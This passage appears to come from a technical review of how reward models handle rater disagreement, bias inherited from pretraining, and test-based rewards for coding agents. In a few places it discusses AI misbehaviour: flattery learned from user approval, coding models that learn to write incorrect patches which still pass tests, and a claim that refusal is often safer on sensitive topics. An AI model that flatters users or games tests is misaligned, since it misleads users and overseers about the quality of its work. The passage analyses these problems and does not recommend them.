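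The prompts also limit the dataset. Raters could write about politics or religion in their own prompts, but Llama 3.3 wrote the prompts shared by many raters, with instructions to avoid politics and physical health. Those instructions would have excluded the tired user's question. Llama 3.3 also wrote all the responses, so raters could choose only from the range of "diverse values" it produced.

### Disagreement that the reward model ignores

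Even when a dataset includes disagreement, the reward model may not learn it. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had released only combined ratings. They called a pair contested if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

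The researchers then read samples of contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
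| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The three researchers who did the classification had to use judgment, and they agreed only moderately with one another. Still, errors account for a minority of the contested pairs. Most involve a choice that could reasonably go either way, such as whether to answer a question about necklaces in 53 words or 356.

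A Bradley-Terry model should predict 50% for a pair of responses that divides raters evenly. When the researchers trained one on MultiPref's majority labels, the average probability it gave its higher-scored response was 79% on pairs where raters agreed and 80% on contested pairs. The average was 82% on pairs where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every individual rating lowered the averages for agreed and contested pairs to 67% and 66%, which made the model less confident overall but no better at distinguishing the pairs people would dispute.

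Outside the Borda theorem's ideal case, a reward model must predict from the text how raters would split. If raters usually prefer detail, the model can score a detailed response to a new prompt much higher than the alternative, whether or not people would disagree about which is better.

A reward model that predicts a range of scores, as in distributional preference learning, can identify disputed pairs somewhat better than one that predicts a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to predict how many raters would call a response slightly or much better, and how many would call it a tie. They then measured how often each method rated a contested pair as more disputed than an agreed one. Guessing would do so half the time. Single-score models did so 40% to 49% of the time, while the new model reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy. A version that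 predicted the spread of ratings on a five-point scale reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These rates are high enough to help a developer decide which responses to review by hand, but the model would miss many disputes.

Language models used as judges have the same weakness. One picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which human raters disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. Replacing human raters with such a judge would therefore not, by itself, make the reward more sensitive to disagreement.

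### A reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group of raters its own reward model. The developer chooses the number of groups, and an algorithm sorts the raters into them. Starting with one model per group, the algorithm assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The method needs several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made them, but no demographic information.

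The policy then trains for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise it.

In the larger tests, GPT-4 simulated the raters from written descriptions of two groups' preferences. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times larger. The clustering sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds. On one pair of groups, the MaxMin policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward won 56% and 52% of the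 time with equal groups, and 55% and 45% with a ratio of ten to one.

The comparison with equal groups is probably the fairest, because the paper describes the clustering on an even mix of raters. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points, but the smaller group did better under MaxMin in all three pairs of groups tested, which is more persuasive than any one result. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, adds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models is computationally demanding.

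A deeper difficulty is telling which group is worst off. In the Pell Grant example, suppose both groups score 0 when a response leaves the grant out, while mentioning it gives high-income students a score of $-1$ and low-income students a score of 10. If the policy mentions the grant with probability $q$, the groups' average scores are $-q$ and $10q$. The high-income group is worse off for any $q>0$, so the rule sets $q=0$ and the low-income students never hear about the grant.

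Subtracting 5 from all of the low-income group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. But the averages become $-q$ and $10q-5$, and the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at $q=5/11$. Without the drift penalty, the policy would then mention the grant about 45% of the time. Comparisons can't show which version of the scores is right, so somebody has to decide what counts as an equal starting point.

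The rule also ignores how many people are in each group. That protects small minorities, but it would protect bad-faith raters too. If the algorithm created a separate group for contractors who deliberately choose the worst response, the rule would treat that group's reward the same as any other group's.

### When the group is small

A small group's reward is also fitted to little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the MaxMin experiments with groups of different sizes. The smaller group's results came close to the majority's only once it supplied about 20% of the data. A group that supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons has only 100 for estimating its reward, and the error in such an estimate falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

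Their remedy is to learn from everyone what the groups have in common. If $\phi(x,y)$ is a response's list of features, each group's reward is

$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot B\,w_u.$$

The matrix $B$, estimated from all raters' comparisons, combines the features into a small number of traits, such as correctness or brevity. Each group has its own weights, $w_u$, for those traits. These weights must come mainly from the group's own comparisons, but the experiments used only 2 or 16 weights per group, whereas a separate reward model would need one for each of its many internal features.

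In a test with film reviews, the majority preferred short reviews and the minority preferred short, positive ones. When the minority's share was 1%, its average score rose from 0.59 under MaxMin to 0.69. A policy trained on the true preferences scored 0.81. In a second test, on school mathematics, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted elaborate ones.

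| Minority's share of the data | Minority's score, MaxMin | Minority's score, shared traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped while the minority was small, but the separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin's score was lower at 5% than at 1%, even though more data should help, so chance probably affects the results.

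Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the preferences of two groups that had something in common, which is the situation their method suits. They also assumed that the developer already knows each rater's group. If the developer defines groups by nationality, the Community Alignment survey suggests that most of the disagreement will remain within those groups.

### Rewards that divide as people do

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid choosing groups. They train several reward models, called an ensemble, and give each a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to one. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of responses,

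$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,a)>r_j(x,b)\big]=p(a,b),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if model $j$ prefers $a$ and zero otherwise, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$. For the tired user, models with a total weight of 0.73 would prefer the candid answer and the rest the reassuring one. An ensemble can also represent the three raters whose majorities went in a circle. Three reward models, one for each rater's ranking, reproduce all three 67–33 splits, which no single score can do.

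A small ensemble can come close to perfect calibration. Suppose a developer could pick $k$ people at random and copy their preferences exactly. On a pair where a share $p$ prefers the first response, the expected squared error would be $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 people, it would be at most 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points or less, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always find one, even for a single prompt.

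They therefore build the ensemble step by step. The first reward model trains on the share of raters who chose each response. Each later model trains on the remaining error, and the algorithm then readjusts all the weights. The method needs several judgments of each pair but no record of who made them. The four datasets in the tests averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgments per pair, although in one the judgments came from models.

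Two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single ranking on held-out pairs, and the gains levelled off at about six. The single ranking is a fairly weak baseline because it is scored as if it predicted that everyone prefers the higher-ranked option. On the 73–27 pair, its squared error would be $0.27^2$, or 0.073, while a Bradley-Terry model can predict 73% and have no error. The comparison makes more sense for a policy under strong optimisation, because its behaviour depends on the ranking and little on the size of the majority.

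Calibration doesn't determine which opinions go together. Suppose half of raters want candid answers about health and the rest want gentle ones, while half want short answers about travel and the rest want long ones. An ensemble could match these data if half its reward models rewarded candour and brevity and the other half gentleness and length, or if the pairings were swapped. The reward models therefore need not represent any real group, and a user who picks one for its candour may get longer or shorter travel advice than they want.

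Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. This could exclude views in favour of behaviour most people would reject, but it could also exclude the views of an unpopular minority. Whoever sets the threshold for removal is therefore deciding whose views count.

### A reward for each person

A personal reward takes a description of the user as an additional input. In variational preference learning, which Halpern and colleagues cite as an example, that description is a latent variable, a short list of numbers that nobody observes directly. A network called the encoder reads a few of a person's earlier comparisons, $C$, and outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid C)$ over the latent variable $z$. The reward model then scores responses with $z$ as an input. Training maximises

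$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's choices. The second keeps the description close to a common starting distribution, $p(z)$, unless the comparisons justify moving away from it.

A few comparisons can show which group a person probably belongs to. Suppose 27% of people prefer reassurance, the rest prefer candour, and everyone follows their preference four times out of five. After someone picks the reassuring response once, the probability that they prefer reassurance rises from 27% to 60%. After three such choices, it is 96%. If the responses in each pair were equally candid, the probability would stay at 27%. A personal reward therefore depends on varied candidate responses even more than a pooled reward does.

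No one has to define groups in advance, but the developer chooses how many numbers describe a person and which comparisons a new user answers. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, earlier work on personalised rewards relied on simulated disagreements whose features and frequencies the researchers had set. Real people are harder to summarise because, as Halpern and colleagues note, raters with the same recorded traits can still disagree sharply, and preferences change with the context.

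### How policy training can undo the work

A model's answers can lose disagreement that the reward preserves. In preference collapse, training amplifies the majority's preference until other responses nearly disappear, as happened to the reassuring answer in the tired user's case under strong optimisation. Under the standard objective, the policy gives each response as often as raters prefer it only if $\beta=1$ and the starting model was equally likely to write either response. If 73% of raters prefer the candid answer and the starting model already favoured it by nine to one, the trained model gives that answer 96% of the time even at $\beta=1$.

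One remedy is to change the penalty so that the objective rewards variety directly, by maximising the average of $r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which gives exactly 73% and 27%. This works for a short list of sensible responses. Over all possible text, it would also give some probability to an enormous number of nonsensical responses, so a developer would need to restrict it to plausible ones.

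An ensemble can also avoid the problem if the developer trains a separate policy for each reward model. Each policy can then produce one answer almost exclusively, and choosing a policy at random according to the weights still gives the candid answer 73% of the time. Averaging the rewards to train one policy recreates the problem. If each reward model scores its preferred answer one point higher, the candid answer's average lead is 0.46, and with $\beta=0.1$ the policy favours it by about 99 to 1.

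Random choice suits stories or gift ideas better than medical advice, where a draw shouldn't decide whether the tired user hears about a serious illness. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing several answers, combining them into one, or letting users pick a viewpoint. For sensitive subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

### Would personal rewards confirm what people already believe?

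Critics worry that a personal reward would create an echo chamber. If a user approves of answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly. The policy will then produce more such answers, and the user's next ratings will reinforce the pattern. The GPT-4o update showed that user approval can favour flattery even when everyone shares one model, and a personal reward would tailor the flattery to each user.

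A pooled reward also has this problem, because a model trained on it gives everyone answers that suit the majority. People who share the majority's views hear them confirmed, while everyone else encounters those views in every conversation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues want models to be able to learn a wide range of preferences, but they do not recommend steering a model towards whatever preference a user has.

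Halpern and colleagues argue that a small ensemble reduces the risk because it offers a few broad viewpoints and cannot fit each person closely. That seems right about extreme personalisation, but a user who always picks the most agreeable of eight viewpoints may still hear little disagreement. Showing several answers side by side would do more to prevent this. None of the experiments with group rewards or ensembles followed users over time, so they didn't measure how large the effect would be.

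Length, formatting and technical level account for many contested pairs, and adapting these to the user does little to confirm anyone's beliefs. As a more practical limit, a developer could let the personal part of the reward control only these features and leave factual accuracy and safety to a part that everyone shares. If the tired user had preferred reassurance in every earlier conversation, the personal part could make the answer gentler, while the shared part kept the serious causes and the advice to see a doctor.

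## Released reward models examined: whose opinions they score highly

Datasets show what raters chose, but a reward model also scores responses that no rater saw. Academic and open-source groups have released many reward models, so researchers can test them directly by attaching an answer to a question and reading off the score. A reward model returns a number for any text, so this works even for questions about abortion or immigration, on which a chatbot may refuse to give its opinion.

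### Scoring the answers to an opinion poll

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put survey questions to seven open reward models. The main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls, which records how 60 demographic groups in the United States answered. Elle gave each reward model a question, the list of choices and one of the choices as the answer, then did the same for every other choice. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one:

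$$D_M(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

The next step compares these shares with a group's real answers, $D_G$. The Wasserstein distance $W$ measures how many steps along the answer scale people would have to move, on average, for the two to match. With $N$ choices it can be at most $N-1$, so the alignment on one question is

$$1 - \frac{W(D_M, D_G)}{N-1},$$

and Elle averaged this over all the questions.

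One question asks how likely robots or computers are to do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Suppose a reward model scores the four answers, from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen", at 2, 1, 0 and −1. These scores convert to shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If a group's answers split 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, the distance is 0.99 steps and the alignment is 0.67.

The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, where Elle used a similar measure, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. But when Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by alignment for each reward model, the rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order). The reward models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, while people with more extreme political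 views were among those they matched worst.

The reward models agreed most on how to rank income groups (correlation 0.91) and political parties (0.83). They agreed less on region (0.45) and education (0.42), the two attributes in the headline finding. Citizenship has only two groups, so its correlation of 0.05 means that five reward models ranked one group first and two ranked the other first.

Elle considers the shared ranking more worrying than the absolute figures because training depends on relative scores. However, training compares responses rather than groups, and two reward models could rank the groups the same way while favouring different answers.

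The method is also sensitive to the scale of the scores. Dividing the four scores in the example by ten would keep their order but change the shares to 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, and alignment with the same group would rise to 0.88. A reward model that gives all answers nearly equal scores will match any group whose answers are spread evenly, and will match poorly with a group whose members all give the same answer. People with extreme views probably answer more uniformly than most, so this could explain part of the shared ranking. Running the same analysis on a hypothetical reward model that scores every answer equally would show how much.

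Elle also tested whether describing a group would shift the scores towards that group's opinions. Some prompts contained a short autobiographical statement, some told the reward model to answer as a member of the group, and others included a survey question with the group's answer. The effects were statistically significant but tiny (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and most of the reward models matched the target group better with no description. This is not very surprising, because most reward models, unlike personalized ones, get no information about the rater during training. Adding "the user is a retired farmer" to the input of an ordinary reward model is therefore unlikely to make its scores reflect a retired farmer's preferences.

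### Every possible one-word answer

An audit based on a survey tests only the answers that a pollster thought of. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead tested every possible single-token response. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that language models read and write, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. For each of ten open reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, the researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", gave each token in turn as the response, and sorted the tokens by score.

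Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma scored "love" highest, followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope", and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly, and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness data had more influence on the Gemma-based model and helpfulness data had more influence on the Llama-based one.

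On this one question, the variance of the scores also differed between reward models, from less than 0.001 for one to about 12 for another, so differences in scale like those that affect Elle's measure occur in practice.

Some words for groups of people scored very badly. "Homosexuals" came second from the bottom of the Llama-based model's entire vocabulary, below "jihadists". To compare such results with human opinion, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors rank one of two Wikipedia subjects above the other. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 subjects. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Overall, a typical reward model agreed with the visitors on the order of nearly two thirds of pairs, and two reward models agreed with each other on more than three quarters. The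 visitors were volunteers who also saw pictures, so their choices are only a rough guide to human opinion in general, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

A reward model can score mentions of a group low without treating the group as bad. When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring short sequences of tokens under one of the reward models, "Jews" appeared in the results for both the question about the greatest thing and the same question about the worst thing. Any mention of the group seems to lower the score. Christian and colleagues attribute this to training data in which such words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected responses, and the audit of Anthropic's dataset found a similar imbalance in its prompts. A chatbot trained on such a reward might avoid talking about some people altogether, which is a different harm from insulting them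 and harder to notice.

The wording of the question also affected the scores. When the question asked for the best thing, most of the reward models' scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, half of them showed the opposite pattern. This is partly what a competent model should do, since negative words are the relevant answers to the second question. But one ranking was not simply the reverse of the other, because code fragments scored badly on both questions and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. An auditor who asks only about the best thing therefore can't infer what a reward model would penalise.

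After allowing for how positive or negative each word was, more frequent words also scored higher in eight of the ten reward models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best". Raters had no obvious reason to reward frequency, and Christian and colleagues suspected that the scores partly reflected word frequencies learned in pretraining.

### A preference that came from no rater

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it could inherit more than word frequencies. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) re-examined the ten reward models to see whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a pattern. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("family", "friendship"). They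 also asked 54 versions of the question, half for the best thing and half for the worst.

For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate, and both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 5 against 0 for Gemma and 3.7 against 2.3 for Llama.

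The researchers then looked for the same lean in the language models before any reward training. A small Llama model gave agency words higher probabilities, relative to other words, than a small Gemma model did. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They found it again by a second route. The formula for the score in direct preference optimisation, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant, works for any two language models. One can treat Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, and ask what reward would have turned one into the other. In raw form the answer is dominated by junk. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a hundred million under Llama gets a huge score, although neither model would ever write it. So the researchers weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

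$$\tfrac12\big(p_{\text{Llama}}+p_{\text{Gemma}}\big)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{Llama}}}{p_{\text{Gemma}}}.$$

If Llama answers "Freedom" 60% of the time and Gemma 10%, the word scores 0.63, while the junk token scores almost zero. In the actual comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" ranked first of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models the researchers tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

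The evidence above leaves open whether the released reward models differed because their developers had used different data or settings. Christian and colleagues ruled this out with a controlled experiment. They trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. One pair of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and other pairs used between 13,000 and 106,000 from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The researchers saved each reward model every 1,000 training steps and scored the whole vocabulary again.

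In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and shrank as their scores converged. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "decision". The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training, before it had closed. Separate runs with more data ended with a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. The source of the data had little effect.

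That number shouldn't be taken as a general safety threshold. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and its gap with the other two did not close even with the largest dataset. A pair of reward models from another team still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team had added a penalty to preserve the underlying model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues note that this may well have preserved the model's leanings too. The result therefore shows that a large dataset does not guarantee that the gap will close, but it leaves open how much of the gap a reward model trained without the penalty would keep.

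In the controlled runs, both reward models were trained on the same rater choices, so those choices cannot explain the difference between the models. Some of what a reward model encodes as human preference therefore came from its pretraining text rather than from raters. People wrote most of that text, so these preferences still came indirectly from people, but nobody had asked the writers to judge responses. The experiment doesn't show which reward model, if either, was closer to what the raters would have said about love and freedom.

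This kind of inheritance is to be expected where the comparisons provide no information about a topic, as with faith when every response was secular. Few raters compare one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the comparisons barely constrain those scores, and training is unlikely to move them far from where they were in the starting model. The inherited part is probably smaller on questions that raters judge every day.

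### What a reward model takes from its labels

To measure what raters contribute, an auditor needs to compare the same reward model before and after it learns from them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used such a pair from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The earlier model had learned from summarization and question-answering datasets, and the later one had also learned from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

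The researchers had GPT-4 mark every response in Anthropic's data for 19 features, including whether it was harmless, helpful or eloquent. They then fitted a regression,

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{k}\beta_k\, t_k + \varepsilon,$$

where $t_k$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 if not, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two responses in pair $i$ have in common. The coefficient $\beta_k$, which they call the feature imprint, is the number of points the feature adds to the score when the others stay the same. For harmlessness it rose from −0.85 in the earlier reward model to 2.09 in the later one, whose scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. For eloquence it fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So the reward model did pick up the value that Anthropic's raters had judged, but polished writing still earned extra points.

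On 26% of the pairs, the later reward model gave the higher score to the response the rater had rejected. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. Comparing the two reward models divides the pairs into four kinds.

| Before and after training on Anthropic's data | Share of pairs | GPT-4 sided with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the rater, then agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed both times | 48% | 86% |
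| Disagreed both times | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed, then disagreed | 8% | 47% |

The last column leaves out the 73% of pairs where GPT-4's marks favoured neither response. Among the rest, when the reward model disagreed with the rater both times, GPT-4 usually agreed with the reward model.

Some of this "resistance" may be desirable. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with these raters, so many labels are probably close calls or mistakes. A reward model that has learned what most raters want should disagree with those labels. Revel and colleagues found that disagreement was more common when the rejected response had good features or the chosen one had bad ones, which is some evidence for this explanation. A more worrying possibility is that GPT-4 and the reward model share a leaning from similar pretraining text, and that both override raters who meant what they chose. The table can't distinguish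 between the two explanations, but asking several new people to judge the 18% would help.

In a final test, another language model reworded a random 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters dropped from 74% to 71%. Tone was the only feature that clearly mattered. If the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to preferring the rejected response rose by 13%.

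### Do the scores predict what a trained model will do?

None of these four audits trained a policy, so any conclusion about chatbots is an inference. That inference is weak for responses that the starting model would almost never write, because under the exact solution for the best policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, they stay rare at nearly any score. Such responses make up most of a 128,000-token ranking. They also include the highest-scoring longer answers that Christian and colleagues found by search in 2025, which were often ungrammatical strings with emojis. Training depends on the differences in score between responses that the policy might actually produce.

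The same formula suggests that an inherited lean could count twice, once in the policy and once in the reward model. Suppose a Gemma policy starts out favouring "love" over "freedom" by 3 to 1, and a Gemma-based reward model scores "love" half a point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy favours "love" by about 8 to 1. If a Llama-based reward model scored "love" half a point lower instead, the ratio would be about 1.1 to 1. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that if a reward model favours the phrasing of the language model it was built from, a policy from the same family may score highly regardless of quality.

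Audits of the same bias can also disagree. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, including some policies scored through their implied rewards. One reward model, ArmoRM, was almost perfectly neutral when sentences about occupations differed only in their pronouns. On a second test, which offered a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of a sentence, it chose the gender stereotype in about two thirds of pairs, the strongest lean of the five reward models studied closely. Another reward model looked neutral overall on the second test because its preference for stereotypes about gender and occupation offset its preference against those about race and religion.

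Small changes in wording could affect the results more than the bias under study. One reward model preferred an irrelevant sentence to a stereotyped but coherent one in 56% of pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, the share fell to about 13%. Elle used a single format for the main survey experiments and checked other formats on only one question, so the ranking of groups needs to be repeated with several formats. The family of the underlying language model was a better predictor than benchmark rank of how well a reward model avoided stereotypes, which fits the evidence on inheritance.

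Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, traced a bias from preference labels into a policy. In a task where a model recommends one of two jobs to a person, they flipped a growing share of the labels towards gender stereotypes. They trained ordinary reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of several candidate responses, and then trained a language model to imitate the picks. The more labels they flipped, the more often the language model recommended stereotyped jobs. Its film recommendations shifted in the same direction, although the labels were only about jobs. Rewards built from written criteria passed on much less of the bias.

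A consistent bias in a reward model can therefore reach users and spread to subjects that the raters never judged. But Gaebler and colleagues planted a strong bias in the task they trained on, which is a much easier case than a mild preference for "freedom" in one-word answers. They also selected from fixed sets of candidates. In reinforcement learning, the policy can move toward whatever scores well, which might amplify a bias further, or the drift penalty might limit it first. To test inheritance directly, researchers could take two reward models trained on the same comparisons, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, use each to train a copy of the same policy, and then look for differences in ordinary conversations.

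The audits also cover only open reward models that return a single number, and most of these models are small. Companies don't release the reward models used to train their main assistants, and the generative graders that several companies now use may favor different opinions.

A developer with access to the reward model could run a more useful audit by testing responses similar to those the policy produces. In the tired user's case, the developer would prepare many pairs of full answers that differ in candour and little else, phrase the user's question in several ways, and compare the average score gap with the 0.99 that a 73–27 split implies. Scoring the same pairs with reward models built on two different language models would then show how much of that gap depends on the starting model.

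## Coding agents rewarded by tests: which values a passing test carries

A test suite contains no pretrained model, so its reward can't inherit a lean towards "freedom" or "love" from one. It also needs no raters to score a response. Developers of coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software by themselves, therefore rely heavily on tests for reinforcement learning. But people decided what each test checks, usually for reasons that had nothing to do with training a model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report from the team at Alibaba that develops the Qwen models, describes how several such rewards work and what happened when models trained on them.

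### From a merged change to a training task

Most of the raw material comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Someone reports a problem in an "issue". A contributor then proposes a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) decides whether to merge it. Careful contributors include new tests with their fix.

The Qwen team's pipeline turns a merged pull request into a training task in four steps.

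1. It separates the fix from the tests that came with it.
2. It restores the code to its state before the fix, in an isolated software environment.
3. It builds a script that runs the tests and returns a pass or a fail.
4. It confirms that the script fails on the old code and passes once the original fix is in place. If not, a language model repairs the script.

The model being trained receives the problem description and the old code, and earns the reward if its own patch passes the tests. SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks for coding agents, works similarly. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, SWE-bench runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, as well as tests that passed before and should still pass.

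The contributor who wrote the tests had the most influence over what counts as success. They were protecting one fix in one project and already knew how that fix worked. The tests cover speed or the handling of malicious input only if someone thought that worth testing. Readability rarely counts, because most tests run the code without examining how it is written.

The pipeline's builders chose to take tasks only from projects that add tests when they fix bugs, so the training data reflects the habits of well-tested open-source software. They also disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it, which limited how the model could work.

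All patches that pass the tests earn the same reward. The Qwen team lists this as an open problem, because a patch that hides a symptom can earn the same reward as one that removes its cause. As with Tulu 3's mathematics problems, the ideal trained policy keeps two passing responses in the same proportion as the starting model did, so which of them it writes depends largely on the starting model's habits. If that model wrote a quick workaround four times as often as a proper repair, and both pass, the ratio stays at four to one.

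### Wrong passes and wrong failures

A test can pass a patch that doesn't solve the problem or fail one that does. Suppose a share $a$ of incorrect patches pass, a share $b$ of correct ones fail, and the model writes a correct patch with probability $q$. If a pass earns $\alpha$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \alpha\big[(1-b)\,q + a\,(1-q)\big] = \alpha\big[a + (1-a-b)\,q\big].$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a model that is always right earns $0.9\alpha$ and one that is always wrong earns $0.2\alpha$. Becoming more accurate still increases the reward, although by less than it would if the tests made no errors. This holds only if the errors are random. A model in training can learn which incorrect patches pass and write more of those, which raises $a$.

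Some of the tasks the team examined were badly flawed. In one, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required an unrelated operator, so a correct loop alone would fail. Another instruction referred to comments in a private chat channel. A third described a package that failed to import when an optional component was missing, but the tests checked plasma physics calculations. In a fourth task, the expected output contained the original developer's typo, so a model could pass only by reproducing it.

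The team divides these flaws into two kinds: instructions too unclear for an engineer to attempt the task, and tests that don't match the instruction. Tests that are stricter than the instruction cause correct solutions to fail, and tests that are more lenient let incorrect ones pass.

The team built a quality judge to answer both questions for many tasks. The judge is a language model that can explore the code and run commands. The researchers compared its verdicts with human annotations using the F1 score, which combines the share of positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true cases found. The judge scored above 90% on clarity in every version tested, but only 75% to 81% on whether the tests matched. The second question is harder because the judge has to determine what behaviour the tests cover.

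Flawed tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it solved often, so repeated failure may be a poor measure of difficulty. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two SWE-bench variants and left results on a third about the same.

The Qwen team acknowledges that the real intention behind a change may depend on offline discussions, a project's conventions or a maintainer's expectations. Filtering out tasks with unclear instructions makes the reward more reliable, but it also gives the model less practice with cases in which an engineer would have to ask a question or infer what a colleague meant.

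### Passing without solving the task

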